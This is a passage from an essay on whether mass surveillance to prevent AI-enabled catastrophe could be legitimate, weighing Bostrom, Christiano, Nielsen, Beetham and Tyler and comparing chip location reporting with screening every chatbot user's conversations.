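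He offers two replies. The first is that the system could be designed so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate and officials see only the information they need. The second is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

The first reply depends on safeguards surviving for decades. Singapore assured people that police would not use contact-tracing data, but another law overrode that assurance within a year. Flock's plate-reader network logged every search, but some officers still used it to stalk people. Bostrom also counts nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes as a benefit of the freedom tag. This benefit would give governments a strong reason to extend the tag's use from mass murder to burglary and then to minor offences, even though his argument supports suppressing only what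 a very large majority strongly opposes.

The second reply would be stronger if governments usually gave up surveillance powers once a system designed in calmer times was available. Otherwise, that system would be available to whoever took power during the panic.

### Watching things instead of people

In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) starts from a worry much like Bostrom's, that technology may advance until one person's share of the world's resources is enough to destroy the world. He agrees that society would have to change a great deal, but he would direct the surveillance at objects rather than people.

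For AI, this favours tracking chips and inspecting data centres over monitoring what people type. An inspector can count chips without learning anyone's religion, friends or politics, and counting them gives people no reason to censor what they type. Limited polling on chip security suggests that the public may find this kind of monitoring easier to accept.

Tracking hardware rather than people protects privacy only while the dangerous activity requires rare, specialised materials or equipment. In Bostrom's thought experiment about nuclear weapons that are easy to make, governments could not track every battery and piece of glass. Similarly, if a dangerous model could run on an ordinary laptop, tracking the hardware would mean monitoring almost every laptop, and therefore much of what people do. This is a reason to use chip monitoring early and to be careful about which models developers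 publish.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen questions both the hypothesis and the form of surveillance Bostrom imagines. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without stronger policing or world government. He thinks many people who work on technology assume they live in the friendly world without arguing for it. He takes the possibility of a vulnerable world seriously but suspects there are ways to address it other than total surveillance.

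Nielsen then asks whether anyone could design surveillance that suppressed catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. Efforts to build provably safe AI work only if developers choose to use the safe methods, and he sees an advantage in surveillance because it could also detect developers who did not.

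He is encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency, given how much they know, seem to have done little harm to individuals compared with the East German secret police. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely split the work between bodies with different motives, and have faced little competition. Designers have therefore barely tried some of the most obvious ways to prevent abuse.

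The comparison with East Germany is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple can't arrest anyone and the harm a monitoring agency does may depend more on the government it serves than on how much data it holds. Nielsen says he does not offer these organisations as a model. He poses a research question rather than a design, and leaves open how to define "beneficial" or check the guarantees. As a small first test, a cloud company could try to prove to an inspector that none of its customers was running a banned training job, without revealing who the customers were or what else they were doing.

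## Whether public acceptance would make such monitoring legitimate

Bostrom presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would want much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. From there it is a short way to an argument that he does not make himself:

1. People accept more monitoring when it prevents a more serious harm.
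2. A catastrophe caused by AI would be worse than any crime.
3. People would therefore accept far more monitoring to prevent such a catastrophe than they accept now.
4. Monitoring that people accept is legitimate, so this monitoring would be legitimate.

### Severity and probability

In the Home Office survey, people accepted police facial recognition more readily for murder than for antisocial behaviour. In other studies, the severity of the harm mattered much less. Acceptance of phone tracking in the UK hardly changed as COVID-19 deaths rose, and American ChatGPT users thought sharing their conversations to fight terrorism was no more appropriate than sharing them to improve the service. Acceptance also depends on more than the number of victims. In one US survey, licence-plate readers were very widely accepted for finding missing children, although the harm usually threatens one child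 at a time.

The British respondents judged searches for people the police already suspected. Their answers are good evidence that severity matters when there is a suspect, but little evidence about monitoring that starts without one.

An AI catastrophe would certainly be worse than a murder if it happened. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, the death of 15% of the world's population, is about 1.2 billion people. But the case for monitoring also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the monitoring would help:

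expected deaths prevented = probability of the catastrophe × share of that risk the monitoring removes × deaths if it happens

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 1.2 billion people has a 1% chance of happening over the next decade, and monitoring would reduce that chance by a tenth. Monitoring would then prevent 1.2 million deaths on average. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and monitoring would reduce it by a hundredth, it would prevent 120. These numbers are invented, but experts disagree widely enough about both the chance and the reduction that neither result is absurd. Someone could accept monitoring in the first case and reject it in the second while believing the catastrophe would be equally bad in both.

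### How an AI catastrophe differs from a crime or an epidemic

During the pandemic, governments published daily death counts. Nobody can publish a similar count for a catastrophe that has not happened, and people can reasonably doubt that it ever will. Even an enormous danger that everyone recognises may not lead to drastic measures. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted the reality of the nuclear threat during the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although the obstacle there was governments' failure to agree rather than public opinion.

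Live facial recognition works from a watchlist. Software that looked for AI misuse would have no such list, so it would have to check everyone for signs of misuse. Far more Americans in YouGov's poll accepted online monitoring of suspected terrorists than of US citizens, so the lack of specific suspects could reduce support for such software by more than the severity of the harm increases it.

A time limit, which won over some opponents of phone tracking in the UK, would also be hard to offer. A government could promise to delete old records of AI use, but it could not honestly promise to stop collecting new ones while the dangerous knowledge existed.

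If the monitoring worked, few people would notice. Support for England and Wales's contact-tracing app fell even though the app seems to have worked. Something similar happened with policing over a longer period. *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and Effective Law Enforcement* (Tyler, 2015) reports that violent crime in the US fell by 48% after 1993, but confidence in the police barely changed, from 52% of Americans in 1993 to 53% in 2014. People could look up the crime figures, but there would be no such figures for a catastrophe that did not happen, and a sceptic would reasonably say it was never going to happen.

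Officials might also have to keep their reasons for the monitoring secret. In Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear weapons, the US government considers banning nuclear physics research but can't explain why without helping people work out how to make the weapons. A government that learned how a model could help someone make a deadly virus would have a similar problem. It could show the evidence to a few reviewers with security clearance, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers. People who already distrust the government may distrust the reviewers too.

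### Whether a warning event would change opinion

A supporter of monitoring can reply that many people are already worried and that opinion could shift quickly after a disaster. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the UK, most people accepted compulsory phone tracking within weeks of the first lockdown. In Canada, federal ministers began publicly discussing chatbot regulation once they learned that OpenAI had not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages until after the attack, according to The Logic (2026).

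The reply is convincing about speed but less convincing about existing worry, because people who fear AI often want the companies controlled. CTV News' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* reports that 85% of the 1,518 Canadians in a Leger poll wanted governments to regulate AI tools. But the harms that worried them included job losses, which screening everyone's conversations would not address.

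The kind of disaster would matter too. People may want companies to report threats after a chatbot user commits a massacre, but they would have more reason to want inspectors in an AI company's data centres after an accident there. The public would plausibly accept far more monitoring after a visible disaster for which monitoring was an obvious remedy. There is little evidence that it would accept this beforehand, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to prevent the first disaster.

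### Consent given in an emergency

Suppose a government starts screening every chatbot conversation the week after an attack. At the time, 80% of people tell pollsters they approve, but three years later only 40% do. Whether the earlier approval still counts toward the screening's legitimacy depends on what consent is.

*The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham, 1991) distinguishes consent that contains a promise from consent that only expresses support. Someone who signs a contract or votes in an election makes a commitment about the future that binds them whatever their motive. A crowd that cheers a leader, or volunteers in a national campaign, also confer legitimacy, but they promise nothing. They have to keep showing their support, and its effect fades as their enthusiasm does. An answer to a pollster is weaker than either, because the respondent makes no public commitment. On this account,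 the 80% approval would not bind anyone three years later.

A referendum held in the same week would carry more weight. Voters' motives do not matter, so frightened voters bind themselves as much as calm ones, as long as nobody coerces them and they have a real alternative. Thomas Hobbes went further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that even people who promise to obey a power that threatens them give it legitimate authority for as long as it protects them. John Locke thought that people also consent over time, by continuing to judge how a government performs. His view fits emergency monitoring better, because the danger and the government's conduct can both change after the vote. Lawmakers could apply it by ending the screening after a year unless they vote to renew it.

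Regular votes would not solve the whole problem. Beetham describes a circle in which existing power shapes people's options, and people confirm that power by choosing among them. Monitoring could reinforce this circle, because people may be less willing to campaign against a system that records everything they say. A vote to renew the monitoring is therefore weaker evidence of free consent than the vote that began it.

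### Popular but illegitimate, unpopular but legitimate

The monitoring might not be legitimate even if the public approved of it every year. Beetham thinks Max Weber misled social scientists by defining legitimate power as power that people believe to be legitimate. He argues that if Weber were right, the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations rather than anything wrong with how they ruled.

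Beetham replaces the belief with three tests. Power is legitimate to the extent that its holders acquire and use it within established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the people subject to it have shown their consent through public actions. The justification must include a general interest that the system serves, rather than only the interests of those in charge. He has a separate name for failing each test, and three monitoring systems illustrate them:

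| Test | Name for failing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Illegitimacy | South Wales Police used live facial recognition in breach of privacy, data protection and equality law |
| Justifiability | Legitimacy deficit | Singapore's police could lawfully obtain contact-tracing data that a minister had said was only for tracing |
| Consent | Delegitimation | The city council in Flagstaff, Arizona, voted to cancel its contract for licence-plate readers |

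Police facial recognition was already popular in the UK when South Wales Police lost a court case over it in 2020, but the force's use of it failed Beetham's most basic test of legitimacy. Nearly everyone in Singapore came to use the contact-tracing system, but they needed it to enter many public places, so their use of it was not consent. Beetham says that obedience is not enough, because people may obey under coercion.

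Conversely, monitoring can be legitimate even when people dislike it. Many employees would rather their employer did not report their pay to the tax authority. But an elected legislature passed the law that requires this, the law applies to everyone in the same position, most people accept that the state needs revenue, and voters can replace the politicians who keep the law. If a poll found that most people disliked the reporting, that would be a reason to reconsider the law, but it would not make the tax authority's power illegitimate.

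Beetham calls it "quite misleading" to judge whether power is legitimate by asking people if they believe it is. He would look instead at the law, whether the rules fit the society's values, and what people have publicly done. Sargent and colleagues titled their paper *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, but they measured the opinions of 2,000 people, who did not consent to anything by answering the survey. In the text, they mostly use the more careful term "perceived legitimacy". On Beetham's account, surveys are still useful because the conditions people set for monitoring help establish which beliefs a society shares.

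Beetham's tests are also limited because, as a social scientist, he judges power by the beliefs of the society in which it exists. He counts caste systems as legitimate in their time. Monitoring one ethnic group more closely than others could therefore pass his tests if nearly everyone in the society, including that group, thought it proper. To say what would be wrong with that, we need a standard that does not depend on what the society believes.

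### Fair procedure

Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies policing, uses the definition that Beetham rejects. He defines legitimacy as the belief that those in power deserve to make decisions affecting other people's lives, and he argues that this belief comes mainly from fair procedure. People want consistent rules, respectful treatment, signs that officials mean well, and a chance to give their side before officials decide. These matter both when authorities make a policy and when they apply it.

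The evidence closest to AI monitoring comes from counterterrorism. In *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010) interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York by telephone between March and June 2009. They studied what made people willing to work with the police against terrorism and to report signs of danger in their community. Those who thought the police acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate and to cooperate. There was little evidence that cooperation depended on how serious people thought the terrorist threat was or how effective they thought the police were.

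This is a problem for the argument from severity, because the people under the most suspicion did not become noticeably more cooperative when they thought the danger was greater. It does not contradict the British surveys, which compared crimes rather than people and measured acceptance rather than cooperation. The study covers one city at one time, and people who were already inclined to help the police may have judged them more kindly. But cooperation matters a great deal for preventing rare attacks, because software that looks for a few plotters among a billion users will mostly flag innocent people, and a friend who notices something wrong may be a better source. Tyler and colleagues note that law-abiding people may keep their suspicions to themselves if they expect the police to overreact.

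They also cite a study of six British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland. One highly intrusive military operation reduced violence, but two other measures were followed by significantly more violence. The study's researchers suspected that wrongful arrests and imprisonment without trial had undermined the government's legitimacy.

Screening software makes fair procedure difficult. A driver stopped by the police can explain where they are going, but a chatbot user never learns that a reviewer read and dismissed their conversation, so they can't explain it. Telling users afterwards would help innocent people but would also warn a real plotter.

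Fair treatment can also make people accept a rule they should reject. A courteous officer who applies an unjust law consistently may seem legitimate, and Tyler acknowledges that people have followed legitimate authorities' orders to harm others. His research is a good guide to how an operator can gain trust, but it can't establish that the operator deserves it.

### Justification to each person

Liberal philosophers offer a standard of legitimacy based on what each person could accept, so majority approval is not enough to meet it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that the state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as reasonable and rational", can endorse. Immanuel Kant's earlier test was whether every individual could have consented to a law.

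The difference between acceptance and legitimacy shows when errors fall unevenly. If a detector wrongly flags a million of a chatbot's billion users and the errors are spread evenly, each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. But if half of the errors fall on a minority that makes up 5% of users, perhaps because the software misreads their dialect or religious language, their chance is 1 in 100 and everyone else's is about 1 in 1,900. Members of the minority would then face 19 times the risk that others do for the same benefit, yet the majority could be content with the system.

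Severity does matter here. On the more alarming of the two earlier sets of numbers, monitoring lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 6,700. For that benefit, a member of the minority might reasonably accept a 1 in 100 chance that a stranger will read a private conversation. They could reasonably refuse if a false alarm meant armed police at the door, or if the operator could even out the errors and had not bothered. On the less alarming numbers, the benefit is about 1 in 67 million, and hardly anyone in the minority would have reason to agree.

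Such imbalances already occur. In tests that Liberty cites, British police software at certain settings wrongly flagged Black women far more often than white women. *Reflections on Security, Race, and Rights Twenty Years After 9/11* (2021) argues that American counterterrorism rested on the idea that "our" national security came before "their" individual rights. It describes nominally voluntary FBI interviews, surveillance and undercover operations that discouraged Muslim Americans from practising their religion and expressing political dissent. Support from the rest of the population does not answer such a complaint, because they did not bear the burden.

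The liberal standard is hard to apply when people disagree about the danger. Someone can reasonably think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since some experts think so too. Requiring everyone to share the same reasons might therefore rule out almost any monitoring. Some philosophers require only that people could agree on the policy, each for their own reasons. A person who doubts the catastrophe might still support tracking computer chips to enforce export controls, but has much less reason to support a search of their own messages.

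Defenders of monitoring could also appeal to David Estlund's theory of "normative consent". He argues that a refusal to consent is invalid under certain conditions, so an authority can have power over people who never agreed to it. They could argue that nobody can validly refuse a small intrusion that would save a billion lives. If so, the danger itself would justify the monitoring, and public acceptance would matter little. Defenders would then need evidence other than polls to show that the danger was real and the intrusion necessary.

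A good purpose also would not settle who may do the monitoring. John Simmons separates whether it is better to have a state at all from whether a particular state has a right to rule. Similarly, even if someone ought to screen AI users, it would not follow that OpenAI, the FBI or a foreign government may do it. Public acceptance matters most to this question of who may monitor. Many democratic theorists would say that when voters elect a legislature that debates the monitoring, limits it and can end it, the process gives the operator an authority that expert advice could not.

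### People under watch who have no vote

Even a fair vote in one country would leave out most of the people global monitoring would cover. If an American chatbot had a billion users, at least 650 million of them would live outside the US, which has about 340 million people. They could not vote on the law that required reports about them, or for the officials who received those reports.

Canadians have already experienced this on a small scale. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* points out that OpenAI alone decided what to do about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. No Canadian regulator knew about the company's procedures or had the authority to examine them. The Centre would rather the government regulate how companies design their systems than simply make them report private conversations to the police, which would raise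 privacy problems of its own.

Foreigners can also be monitored in the country where they live. *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a March 2025 Axios report that the US State Department would use AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of terrorist sympathies. The students could lose the right to stay in the country but had no vote on the programme.

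Arash Abizadeh similarly argues that democracies must justify coercion to the people subject to it. He thinks a border coerces the foreigners it keeps out, so they should have a say in border policy. If he is right, at least those foreigners who could be arrested or deported because of monitoring should have a say in it too. Others think a democracy owes this justification only to its own members. On that view, foreign users would have only the protection their governments could negotiate.

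A treaty would give those governments a say, but the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the consent of states is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy, partly because states are often the worst violators of human rights. A dictator's signature on a treaty to monitor AI users would hardly count as consent from the dissidents the monitoring exposed. In Buchanan's view, legitimacy would depend instead on whether the scheme protected basic rights and was accountable to the people it affected.

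Bostrom acknowledges that his argument is far from meeting these standards. He writes that if one malicious person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community." To address the danger his vulnerable world hypothesis describes, it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose the necessary measures on everyone else. He presents this as a way to prevent devastation and does not claim that it would be legitimate.

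### Chip location reporting and the screening of every AI user

A more practical test is whether the monitoring meets the six conditions that recurred in the UK citizens' juries. These conditions come from discussions of health data and biometrics in 2020 and 2021, so they are only a rough guide to what a jury on AI would ask for.

The first proposal is chip location reporting, roughly as the Chip Security Act would require. The second is a hypothetical law that would make every AI company scan all its users' conversations and report to the police any suspected plans for mass violence. No country has such a law, but OpenAI's existing practice shows how parts of it might work.

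| Condition | Chip location reporting | Screening every AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the system works | Passes for finding the country a chip is in, but its effect on catastrophic risk cannot be judged | Fails at present |
| Independent review | Cannot be judged until the detailed rules exist | Fails at present |
| Limits on purpose and storage | Passes on the data collected, but storage cannot be judged | Fails |
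| Redress | Cannot be judged | Fails for people who never learn of a false alarm |
| Protection of groups at risk | Largely passes | Cannot be judged |
| Choice | Fails | Fails |

Engineers can test a location check by moving a chip and seeing whether the server detects the move. They can't test as directly whether tracking makes a catastrophe less likely, because smugglers and banned users have ways around it. A company that screens users could measure how many innocent people its software flags, but there are too few real plots to learn how many the software misses.

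The Commerce Department would decide how exporters must check their chips, so the law's text alone can't determine who would review the department. AI companies currently set their own thresholds for reporting users, but a legislature could correct that by having an independent body set them.

**Limits.** A chip's location reveals almost nothing about any individual. The bill's optional register of end users would collect more and would need its own storage limit. User screening has to read everything and keep conversations long enough to recognise warning signs that build up over weeks. Taken literally, the juries' red line against profiling individuals would rule out user screening. The stored conversations would also come to be used for other purposes, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article compares to a ratchet.

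A company wrongly accused because a bad connection slowed its chips' answers would need a way to clear its name. It would at least know about the accusation and could probably afford a lawyer. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but a user whom a reviewer cleared without telling them has no decision to appeal, and restoring an account is not nearly enough redress for a user whom the police have arrested.

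Most errors in chip tracking would affect businesses, although firms in countries known for smuggling might be suspected more often. Nobody outside the AI companies can say which users their screening wrongly flags. They probably include crime writers, people in a mental health crisis and people who discuss religion or war.

Neither chip tracking nor user screening would be voluntary. Some members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council would have let broad public approval replace individual consent for proportionate safety measures. There is a fair case for applying this to chip tracking, since a majority in one US poll supported the bill and the burden falls on companies that choose to deal in a dangerous technology. User screening has no similar poll to support it. People it was meant to catch could also avoid it by running a downloaded model on their own hardware, an option most innocent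 users would lack.

How a government enforced the screening could make it worse. The Canadian legal scholar Geist (2026) warns that making AI companies liable for failing to report users would encourage more corporate surveillance. A company that faced a large fine for missing one attacker but no penalty for reporting a thousand innocent people would report almost anything alarming. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by also penalising careless reports.

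Companies could also screen far fewer people by withholding a model's most dangerous biological abilities from ordinary users and offering them only to researchers who apply, prove their identity and agree to close monitoring. Applicants would know the rules beforehand and could appeal a refusal, while other users could keep their conversations private. This would not address dangerous models that anyone can download, but for models that companies control, it would meet more of the juries' conditions than searching everyone's messages.
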